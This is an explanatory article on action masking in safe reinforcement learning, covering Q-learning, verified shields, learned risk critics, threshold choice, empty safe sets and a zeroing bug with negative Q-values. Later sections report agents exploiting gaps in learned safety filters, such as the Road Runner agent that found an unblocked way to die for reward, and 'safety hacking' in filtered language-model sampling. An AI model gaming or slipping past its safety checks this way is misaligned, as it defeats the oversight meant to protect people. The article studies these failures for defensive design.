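# Action masking in safe reinforcement learning: filtering unsafe actions and choosing when none is left

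## Q-learning, greedy choice and the idea of a safety mask

Action masking removes some of a reinforcement learning agent's possible actions before the agent picks one. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Harm that the reward leaves out has no influence on the agent's choices, so engineers who want to run one near people, vehicles or patients often add a separate safety component. Among the simplest is a safety mask, which labels each action yes or no and limits the agent to the actions marked yes. Some masks come from rules or from a mathematical model of the environment. Others come from a model trained on data, which may reject every action at once, a problem that a carefully constructed rule can avoid.

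### A robot with four moves

A hypothetical robot carries medicine through a hospital whose floor is a grid. At each step it is in a state *s*, which consists of its square and whether the lift beside it is about to open. It takes one of four actions *a* (north, south, east or west), receives a reward *r*, and arrives in a next state *s′*. The reward is 10 for reaching the ward. Any other move earns −1 because it drains the battery, or −2 if it crosses carpet.

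Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates its effect with a corridor of three squares and a single reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every move in every square is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the agent cannot use the values to choose a direction. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route has the highest value.

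The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the estimated total of discounted future reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. The true values satisfy a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this equation into a procedure that needs no map of the building. After each move the agent computes a Bellman target,

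r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ in the next state,

and shifts its old estimate part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [target − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the ward is one square north and one square east of the robot, and the current estimate for going east is 5. The robot goes east, receives a reward of −1 for the move, and reaches a square whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With α = 0.5, the estimate rises from 5 to 6.5, and if the target is still 8 on the next visit, it rises to 7.25. A table can store these estimates for a small grid, but for larger problems a neural network computes them.

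Greedy selection means taking the action with the highest Q-value. During training, the agent also needs to try actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise.

### Adding the mask

If the lift is in front of the eastern square, the robot may run into people who step out without looking when the doors open. The reward has no term for these collisions, and the robot can knock someone over and still deliver the medicine on time. The Q-values are therefore the same whether or not the lift is arriving, and east still has the highest value.

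A safety mask is a function m(s, a) that takes the value 1 if the agent may choose action *a* in state *s*, and 0 if it may not. The actions with label 1 form the safe action set:

A_safe(s) = {a : m(s, a) = 1}.

Masked greedy selection is greedy selection within that set:

chosen action = argmax of Q(s, a) over a in A_safe(s),

where "argmax" stands for the action at which the maximum occurs. For the robot, with the lift about to open, the numbers look like this.

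| Move | Reward now | Best Q-value afterwards | Q(s, a) | m(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, past the lift | −1 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 |
| North, over carpet | −2 | 10 | 7.0 | 1 |
| South, into a wall | −1 | 8 | 6.2 | 1 |
| West, away from the ward | −1 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1 |

Plain greedy selection sends the robot east, but masked greedy selection sends it north instead, for one point less. Once the lift has gone, the label for east returns to 1 and masked selection sends the robot east again.

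A masked action cannot be chosen, however high its Q-value. Even if east were worth 8,000, the robot would still go north. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) discusses masking alongside work on lexicographic preferences, where a lower goal decides only between options that already meet the higher one, just as a dictionary uses the second letter to order only words that share the first. Subtracting a fixed penalty for a risky move works differently, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

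One decision by a masked agent runs through five steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Compute a Q-value for each action.
3. Compute a safety score or label for each action.
4. Drop the actions that fail the safety test.
5. Take the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, built a controller on this plan for insulin dosing and ran it on simulated patients. Every three minutes, the controller chooses from a fixed set of doses. A trained predictor estimates each dose's risk of causing a safety violation in the near future, and the controller removes any dose whose risk exceeds a threshold. The risk must be estimated for each dose, not just for each state, because two doses at the same glucose reading can carry very different risks of low blood sugar. Instead of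 using a single Q-value, they train several Q-functions and move from the most optimistic estimate towards the most pessimistic one as the dose's predicted risk rises. They then apply the mask to these scores. A decision took about 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 62 for a planner that tracks probabilities over the patient's hidden condition.

The filter must also cover exploration, or a random action will eventually be unsafe. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a flight controller that follows a masked ε-greedy rule. Its mask allows an action only if the action is safe for the next step and leads to a state from which safe flight can continue.

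### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

The southern move in the table is harmless but pointless, because there is a wall. It is an invalid action, meaning that the rules of the environment do not allow it to succeed. The eastern move is unsafe because it is possible and may injure someone. The same code can filter out either kind of action, and researchers call both kinds of filtering "masking".

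*Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a tutorial from the widely used test-environment library Gymnasium, covers the masking of invalid actions. A taxi on a grid has six actions, four moves plus picking up and dropping off a passenger. The environment supplies a string of ones and zeros that rules out driving through walls or picking up a passenger who is somewhere else. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) studies the same practice in agents that learn action probabilities directly instead of Q-values. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a mask may exclude irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe actions, whether a person designs the mask or a model learns it.

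The distinction between invalid and unsafe actions matters for safety because unsafe actions are harder to identify. A game program can determine which moves are legal from its own rules, so a mask for invalid actions is normally exact and very easy to obtain. A robot has no such rules for identifying harmful moves. The environment will carry out an unsafe action, and the damage may appear only several steps later, so labelling an action as unsafe requires a prediction. Much of the experimental evidence on masking concerns invalid actions and therefore comes from a setting where the mask is correct by construction.

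### Verified masks and learned masks

A trustworthy prediction can be computed from a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by adapting an idea from program verification. They start from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. From these they construct a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action, and they solve it for the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The resulting "shield" allows an action only if it keeps the system inside that set. In their preemptive version, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step, so it works as a safety mask.

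Their water tank example shows why the calculation has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds to limit wear. Opening it at 95 litres doesn't immediately break a rule, but if nobody draws water, 6 more litres may arrive before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

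*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of a safety mask. Its safety function equals 1 if a calculation has verified the action as safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. The calculation typically computes a set containing every state the action could lead to, including the effects of disturbances, and checks that each state in the set is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. The mask may reject a safe action, which is a false alarm, but it never allows an unsafe one, a missed hazard, as long as the model covers everything the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues write that the method does not apply where no such model exists.

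That condition excludes many settings where people want to use reinforcement learning. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, note that classical shields suit known environments or simple safety requirements, and that more recent work estimates the danger from data instead. A learned mask takes this newer approach. A model trained on past experience predicts the risk of each action, and a threshold turns the prediction into a label, safe or unsafe. The mask needs no equations describing the hospital or the patient, but it can miss hazards and raise false alarms.

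### Replacing or projecting an unsafe action instead

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Two other families of methods let the agent propose any action and correct it afterwards if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues sort the field into these three categories by what happens to an unsafe action.

Action replacement checks each proposed action and executes a different one if the proposed action fails the check. The substitute may be chosen at random from the safe actions or supplied by a dedicated failsafe controller. Goodall and Belardinelli use a form of replacement that trains one policy for the task and another purely for safety. Their system executes the task policy's action only if the estimated risk of taking it and then following the safety policy is below a threshold. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses the action.

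Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, so a steering command of 10 degrees might become 7. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) avoids a simple form of replacement, switching abruptly to the safest available action, because this makes a robot jitter and disregards its task. Its method instead samples up to 200 candidate actions and executes the one nearest to the original that clears a safety threshold. Projection is used mostly in continuous control because it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which discrete choices such as compass moves hardly have.

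Replacing unsafe actions and masking them can lead to the same choice. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a post-posed shield, placed after the learner, to which the agent can submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking. If the agent ranks all its actions by Q-value, this is the same action that masked greedy selection would have chosen.

The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. A mask has to check every action at every step, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas replacement can work with one check and one known safe substitute. Krasowski and colleagues compared the performance of all three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three prevented every violation, and replacement earned the most reward on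 average. That ranking is weak evidence for an agent with a short list of actions, because most of the algorithms in the comparison used continuous actions. For these, Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own form of masking, which works only if the safe actions fill a box centred in the middle of the full range. They report that masking is particularly easy to implement and performs well with discrete actions.

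### When the safe action set is empty

Masked greedy selection takes a maximum over A_safe(s), so the set must contain at least one action. Verified masks can guarantee this by construction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available, because it never lets the system enter a state without a safe continuation. Krasowski and colleagues build the same requirement into their safety function, under which an action is verified only if the states it leads to also have verified actions. A system that starts in a state with a verified action therefore remains in such states.

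A learned mask does not guarantee that any action will pass, because it scores each one separately. Suppose the threshold is a 10 per cent risk, and the predictor returns 12, 15, 20 and 31 per cent for the robot's four moves. The mask then labels all four moves 0, meaning unsafe. Standing still does not always solve this, because doing nothing is usually one of the actions scored, and the mask can reject it too.

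When the mask rules out every action, the argmax is undefined and masked greedy selection gives the agent no action, even though it must still act at the next step. In this case, the greedy branch of Gymnasium's taxi code picks one of the six actions at random. That is harmless on a toy grid, but for a robot in front of an opening lift or an insulin pump, it would mean choosing at random among actions that the mask has marked as dangerous.

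## How a network learns which actions to mask

The network trains on state-action pairs, each labeled with what happened or what a supervisor decided, and learns to predict the label for pairs it has not seen. Designers choose the source of the labels, how far ahead the network predicts, and the threshold for masking an action. Each choice affects which hazards the mask misses.

### Where the labels come from

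The most direct label is an observed violation. A sensor can detect that a robot has fallen even when nobody can specify in advance which movements cause a fall, but the robot has to fall first. Engineers who cannot accept that may instead get labels from a simulator, recordings of past operation (called offline data), written rules about permitted actions, or a person who stops dangerous actions before they happen. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) covers an easier case, in which an exact check exists but takes too long to run on every action in advance. The agent can then learn the mask from error-free labels, which are rarely available for physical harm.

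In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a network to imitate a person's decisions about which actions to block. The person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours and blocked every action that looked catastrophic. The researchers recorded each game image, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. They used this data to train an image network, the Blocker, which then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker substituted another action for each one it stopped, so the system was a form of action replacement, but a mask could use the same learned yes-or-no test.

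The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders as shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner as losing a life on the first level. Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, an earlier version of the Blocker failed, but with a later version the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

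Human labels are expensive when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio of 166 observations per attempt was low because a beginner keeps attempting the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, there was about one attempt in 100,000 observations, and at that rate the 120 examples needed for the mask would have taken 110 days to collect.

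### Harm at the next step and harm later on

Suppose the hospital robot can enter a narrow corridor while a porter pushes a trolley towards it from the far end. Entering does no harm in itself, but once the robot is inside, driving on leads to a collision half the time, while reversing out is safe. Whether the mask should allow the robot to enter depends on what the network predicts.

The simplest target is harm at the next step:

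h(s, a) = P(the next state is a violation, given s and a).

An ordinary classifier can learn this from recorded moves. If a move has label y (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and the network predicts a violation with probability p, training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the recorded label. The correct prediction for entering the corridor is 0, so the mask allows that move.

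That is good enough if a last-moment action can still prevent the harm. Saunders and colleagues chose such catastrophes so that the supervisor needed no skill at the game. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Small risks also add up. A robot that takes a 1 per cent risk of harm at every step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in 100 steps.

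A safety critic instead estimates the probability of a violation at any later time. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with a method they call SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic should satisfy

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)].

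A violation has the value 1 and ends the episode. Every other state takes its value from what follows, as in Q-learning. But a′ is the action that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) takes in the next state, rather than the action with the maximum value. After each recorded move, training shifts the estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation, so the risk spreads backwards from a violation to the moves that led to it. The mask then allows an action if Q_safe(s, a) is at most a threshold ε.

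In the corridor example, with γ_safe = 0.9 and a policy that always drives on, driving on inside the corridor has the value 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Entering therefore has the value 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the robot stays out. But discounting also shrinks the values of distant dangers. An action certain to lead to a collision 22 moves from now scores only 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which is below the same threshold, so the action is allowed.

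The score also depends on the policy. With a policy that reverses as soon as it sees the trolley, entering the corridor has a risk of 0. Srinivasan and colleagues had this problem because their training data included an untrained agent's reckless moves. A critic trained on such data may reject a careful action because careless ones usually followed it. They therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it was already masking the agent's actions.

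Their agents first practised an easier task in which failures did no damage, and then learned a harder one with the mask in place. All three tests were simulations:

- In a navigation task with random disturbances, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It fell in about 1 per cent of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often.
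- A robotic hand learned to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than any of the other methods, but an unmasked agent became better at the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε if the critic is exact, its training data cover everything the agent later encounters, and every safe state has a safe action. Training a network does not guarantee these conditions.

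Later work keeps the critic but changes the future behaviour on which its score is based. *FAITH* (2026) trains a separate network, the backup actor, to find low-harm actions, and uses its choice as the next action in the critic's Bellman target. The score then reflects what a cautious controller could still achieve, although the paper describes its safety test as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic to filter "options", ready-made sequences of actions, in a simulated driving task. There were almost no violations when the critic was trained in advance. When it learned during the task, total violations were 87 and 83 per cent lower than for the two unfiltered methods that also solved the task reliably.

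### Whether a safe continuation exists

A mask can also ask whether the agent would still have a way to stay safe after an action, whatever it is likely to do. A state is viable if some sequence of choices avoids every future violation. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn this property from recorded data. Their method builds on a shrinking series of sets:

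K₀ = all states that are not violations,

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads to Kₖ with certainty.

The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. As k grows, the sets shrink towards the states from which it can stay safe forever. The calculation is similar to the one behind a verified shield, but it uses the recorded moves instead of a model of the environment.

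In each round, a recorded move is labelled 1 if it caused no violation and ended in a state kept in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A network learns to predict these labels from the state. Because a state needs only one good action to be viable, Wang and Zhang keep it if the network estimates at least a 10 per cent chance that a recorded action there would be labelled 1. A later round can remove a wrongly kept state but cannot restore a wrongly removed one, whose loss can also make the states leading to it seem unviable. Wang and Zhang therefore keep any state followed by k safe steps in a row in the recordings, even if the network would remove it.

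Once the sets stop changing, Wang and Zhang train two more networks on pairs of states and actions. Each estimates the probability that the action causes no violation and leads to a viable state. The safety score is the lower of the two estimates, and an action passes only if

min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) ≥ 0.99.

The labels are 0 or 1 regardless of how far ahead the method checks, so it does not give distant dangers less weight the way a discounted critic does.

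Wang and Zhang tested the accuracy of the sets on a simulated car that steers at constant speed and must avoid a round obstacle. The method learned which states were viable from 200,000 recorded moves, and they compared the result with a numerical solution computed from the car's equations. The network misclassified 0.42 per cent of the doomed states as viable and 0.62 per cent of the viable states as doomed. FISOR, an earlier method that uses discounted values, accepted no doomed states but wrongly rejected 5.52 per cent of the viable ones. The share of doomed states that the network accepted dropped sharply over the first few rounds, as the method looked further ahead.

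Wang and Zhang also ran the method on 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks, where it checked the single action that a separately trained policy proposed. The accumulated safety cost stayed within the permitted limit on every task and averaged 3 to 4 per cent of it. Without the check, the same policy earned more reward, but its safety cost came close to the limit. The low error rates apply only to the car, a small problem with many recordings close to the obstacle. For the larger tasks, Wang and Zhang report average costs but not how often the safety test was wrong.

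The corridor example shows how the targets differ. In the second row of this table, a door closes behind the robot, and every action inside the corridor then has a 50% chance of causing a collision.

| Entering the corridor | Harm at next step | Eventual harm if the robot drives on | Eventual harm if it reverses when it can | Next state viable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot can reverse out | 0 | 0.405 | 0 | Yes |
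| Door closes behind it | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | No |

Viability gives the right answer in both rows without reference to a policy, but it doesn't measure the degree of danger. A state with a 1 per cent chance of unavoidable harm and one with a 90 per cent chance are both non-viable, whereas a safety critic can distinguish them. A viability mask also assumes that the agent will take a safe path when one exists.

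### Learning a mask from logical rules

Sometimes people can state exactly when an action is allowed, but the agent cannot tell whether the condition holds. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits. The programmers supply the precondition for writing a 1 in a cell, which is that its row and column contain no other 1. The agent receives only an image, so the network has to learn to tell from the image which facts are true of the board.

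A fact might be "the top left cell contains a 1". The network assigns a probability to every complete combination of facts, through a logical circuit that gives zero probability to impossible ones, such as two digits in the same cell. No one labels the individual digits. The only feedback is whether a move led to a position that broke the rules. To learn from it, the network needs the probability that an action is allowed, which is

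P(a is allowed | s) = the sum of P(m | s) over all combinations m in which the precondition of a is true.

During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how far this figure is from the feedback. When the agent has to act, the system takes the most probable combination of facts and masks every action whose precondition is false in it.

Han and colleagues tested this method on 16 puzzle tasks, which involved solving ordinary and handwritten Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and colouring a network so that neighbouring points have different colours. Depending on the task, between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 5.9 to 98.2 per cent for a competing method that learns probabilistic masks. The gap was largest with ten queens, where the rates were 1.5 and 98.2 per cent.

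The advantage comes from combining rules with data. In one test, Han and colleagues trained their agent on a single forbidden move, and it became less likely to make four related moves. An agent that learned from a penalty alone avoided only the forbidden move. When they replaced the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable.

The method requires someone to write correct preconditions, which is far easier for Sudoku than for a crowded hospital corridor. Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work. Using only the most probable combination also discards the network's uncertainty. If the network assigns a digit a 55 per cent probability of being a 1 and a 45 per cent probability of being a 7, the mask treats it as a 1 and allows moves that would be illegal if it were a 7.

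### Masking when the network is unsure

The mask in *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) takes into account how many similar cases each risk estimate is based on. The agent played Zork, a 1970s text adventure in which the player types commands. Most commands achieve nothing in a given situation, and the game replies with messages such as "you cannot take that". Zahavy and colleagues turned these replies into an elimination signal, 1 for a useless command and 0 otherwise, and trained an action elimination network to predict it.

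For each action a, the method fits a linear prediction θₐ · x(s), where x(s) is the network's numerical summary of the state and θₐ is a list of weights. It removes the action only if

θₐ · x(s) − √(β · x(s)ᵀ Vₐ⁻¹ x(s)) > ℓ.

The square root measures uncertainty. The matrix Vₐ accumulates the summaries of the states in which the agent has tried a, so the uncertainty falls as similar experience builds up. The constant β sets the confidence required to mask an action, and ℓ is the limit. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound, which means the true score is unlikely to be below it. With the limit at 0.6, as in the experiments, an action with a predicted score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.5 and stays available. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the lower bound is 0.7 and the mask removes the action.

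If the true signal is linear in x(s), the method will, with high probability, never remove a valid action, and the number of times it tries an invalid one is bounded. The agent then chooses greedily among the remaining actions. In a part of the game with 215 commands, it learned about as well as an agent restricted to 35 hand-picked commands and much better than one with no elimination. In the full game, with 1,227 commands, its average best score was 16 out of 350, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system that had about 500 commands. With the 131 commands needed to finish the game, it scored 39 after a million steps.

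This rule favours allowing unfamiliar actions. In Zork a bad action wastes a turn, but a robot or an insulin pump needs the opposite rule. A safety mask should add the uncertainty to the estimated risk and reject the action if the total exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and a move has an estimated risk of 4 per cent. The mask rejects the move if the uncertainty is 10 percentage points and allows it if the uncertainty is 2 points. Under the cautious rule, however, an agent cannot gather experience of the actions its mask forbids, so evidence about them has to come from a simulator, recordings or a supervisor.

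Wang and Zhang take the lower of two safety scores, a version of the same precaution that needs little computation. Two networks that start from different random weights tend to give different scores where data are scarce, and the method then uses the more pessimistic one. This gives no protection when both networks make the same mistake.

### Choosing the risk threshold

A low threshold masks many safe actions, and a high one lets more unsafe actions through. The table shows this for a hypothetical predictor that scored 920 safe actions and 80 unsafe ones. In the last column, each missed hazard counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

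| Mask if risk exceeds | False alarms (of 920) | Missed hazards (of 80) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 323 | 3 | 383 |
| 5% | 178 | 8 | 338 |
| 10% | 85 | 15 | 385 |
| 30% | 20 | 30 | 620 |

With this weighting, 5 per cent is the best threshold of the four. If a missed hazard were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best would be 2 per cent, and if it were 10 times as bad, 10 per cent. In general, if a missed hazard is L times as bad as a false alarm and the risk estimates are accurate, the mask should reject an action when its risk exceeds 1/(1 + L). This rule treats all false alarms as equally harmful, but a false alarm does little harm if a nearly equal action remains, and much more if it removes the only good one.

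Researchers often set the threshold by trial instead. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker rejects many actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the game. In the lava task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 but crossed between the pits at 0.2, even though random disturbances could push it in. A 5 per cent limit on eventual harm covers the whole future, while the same limit on next-step harm allows that much risk at every move.

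Learned critics can have high measured rates of both accepting unsafe actions and rejecting safe ones. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, trained a controller called FOCAL on recorded data. It generates 16 candidate actions, removes those that a learned hazard critic rejects, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. This is masked greedy selection over a sample of continuous actions. They then compared the critic's classification of each executed action with what happened in the rest of the episode.

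| Task | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drone running | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Ant circling | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Car circling | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Two other tasks had no violations, and their false alarm rates were 9.2 and 20.3 per cent. Some missed hazards may be due to later decisions, since a safe action counts as a missed hazard if the controller made a mistake afterwards. Even so, moving the threshold here would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better critic, which usually means more data from states close to a violation. The average safety cost still stayed within its limit on every task, so a mask with many errors can be good enough for a benchmark that tolerates some violations.

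### Why greedy selection finds the missed hazards

An error rate measured over all actions can understate the danger, because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value among those that pass. Suppose the hospital robot's move east, past the opening lift, has a 40 per cent risk, but the predictor estimates 8 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the move passes along with the other three. Masked greedy selection then takes it every time, because its Q-value of 8.0 is the highest, whereas random selection would take it one time in four.

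Unsafe actions often have high Q-values because they are shortcuts and the reward leaves out the harm. Their Q-values can also be high through estimation error, because taking a maximum favours actions whose values the agent has overestimated. Overestimates are most likely where the agent has little experience. The risk predictor is probably weakest there too, so an action can look both high-value and safe simply because the agent has rarely tried it.

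*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses the same effect in language models. A program samples several answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward score. If unsafe answers get past the filter, choosing the highest score can make them more common in the output than among the answers that passed.

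The failure in Road Runner shows that an agent that keeps learning after its mask is fixed can find a gap in the mask. The agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others on the screen. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent learned action probabilities, not Q-values, so the problem isn't confined to taking the argmax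 over Q-values, and any agent that repeats what earned a reward will return to a gap once it has found one.

Keswani and colleagues provide some evidence that maximisation does not always select the critic's mistakes. If it did, giving FOCAL more candidates to choose from should have made it less safe. They tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates on five tasks. Going from 1 to 64 reduced the safety cost from 0.40 of the permitted limit to 0 on one task and from 0.50 to 0.31 on another, and it stayed at 0 on the other three. A larger sample is more likely to include an action that is really safe, and FOCAL draws its candidates from a model that stays close to the recorded actions, where the critic has data. The Road Runner agent had no such restriction and could explore for millions of frames. A mask is therefore safer when the agent stays near the data used to train the mask, and an agent that keeps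 learning needs new labels from the places it has begun to visit. Saunders and colleagues propose bringing the human supervisor back to label more data as the agent's behaviour changes.

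## What to do to the Q-value of a masked action: zero, a penalty or removal

Even when a mask labels every action correctly, a program can still select a masked action if it applies the mask badly. Greedy selection takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the program has to exclude masked actions or change their Q-values so that they don't win. It can set a masked Q-value to zero, multiply it by a small factor, subtract a penalty from it, or remove the action from the comparison. These methods all give the same choice when the Q-values are positive and fairly small, so a fault in one is easy to overlook.

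### When zeroing works

Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, with Q-values (8, 5, 2). The mask rejects A and allows B and C. The shortest code multiplies each Q-value by the action's label, 1 if allowed and 0 if rejected, which gives (0, 5, 2). Greedy selection then takes B, the better of the two permitted actions.

If the Q-values are instead (−2, −5, −8), A is still 3 points better than B, and the mask still rejects it. Multiplying by the labels raises A's value from −2 to 0, which gives (0, −5, −8), so greedy selection takes the forbidden action.

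Zeroing is therefore safe only if

max Q(s, a) > 0, with the maximum over the permitted actions.

If a masked action's Q-value is set to zero, greedy selection will avoid that action as long as at least one permitted action has a positive Q-value. If the best permitted value is exactly 0, the masked action ties with it, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

| Q-values of A, B, C | After zeroing A | Greedy choice |
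|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 2 | 0, 5, 2 | B |
| 8, 0, −3 | 0, 0, −3 | A or B (tie) |
| −2, −5, −8 | 0, −5, −8 | A |
| −5, −2, −8 | 0, −2, −8 | A |

In the last row, an agent with no mask would have chosen B. Zeroing makes it choose A, so the agent is worse off than without a mask. In a task where all Q-values are negative, zeroing makes the agent choose a rejected action in every state where the mask rejects anything. If the mask rejects several actions, they all tie at zero, and the agent picks among them without regard to reward or risk.

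Q-values are often negative because many tasks, including the hospital robot's, give negative rewards for using time or energy. When the ward was two moves away, all four of the robot's moves had positive values, so setting east's value to zero would have sent the robot north, as intended. If the ward is seven moves away and γ is still 0.9, east is worth 0.63, north is worth −0.37, and the other two moves are worth less than north. East then has the highest value even when it is set to zero, so the robot drives past the opening lift. An engineer who tested the mask only near the ward would miss this error.

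### A zero inside the learning rule

Goodall and Belardinelli use zero under a condition that justifies it. Their system, RECREG, writes the zero into the Q-table during learning, where the earlier examples applied it at the moment of choice. The update rule is a modified version of the Bellman equation:

(B_safe Q)(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] if action *a* is safe enough in state *s*,

(B_safe Q)(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

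An action is safe enough if some way of continuing after it keeps the probability of a violation below the risk allowed at that step. The operator B_safe takes one table of Q-values and returns another. Learning means applying B_safe repeatedly until the table stops changing.

Their Proposition 2 requires a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, and rewards between 0 and some finite maximum. Under these conditions, repeated application leads to the same final table whatever the starting values. That table holds the best values an agent can achieve with permitted actions only.

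To prove that the process converges, Goodall and Belardinelli apply the operator to two different tables and compare the results. For a masked action, both results are 0. For a permitted action, the rewards cancel, and the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the original tables. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then 8.1, and so on towards zero. The argument holds for bounded rewards of either sign.

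If masked actions are given a Q-value of zero, the sign of the rewards affects whether the final table is correct. When no reward is negative, no permitted action can have a value below 0, so a masked action can at most tie for the maximum. Many argmax functions return the first of several tied actions, which could be the masked one. Goodall and Belardinelli break ties by choosing any available safe action. Ties are common when rewards are rare. In their Bridge Crossing task, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that, so a table that starts at zero has ties in every state until the agent first succeeds.

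B_safe can give wrong values when rewards are negative. Suppose a state has one masked action and one permitted action, which gives a reward of −1 and returns the agent to the same state. With γ = 0.9, taking the permitted action forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. But B_safe values the next state at 0, because the maximum includes the masked action's value of 0, so the permitted action's value settles at −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Learning converges as smoothly as before, but to a value that is 9 too high, and the masked action has a higher value than the permitted one. If the reward is +1 instead, B_safe gives the correct value of 10.

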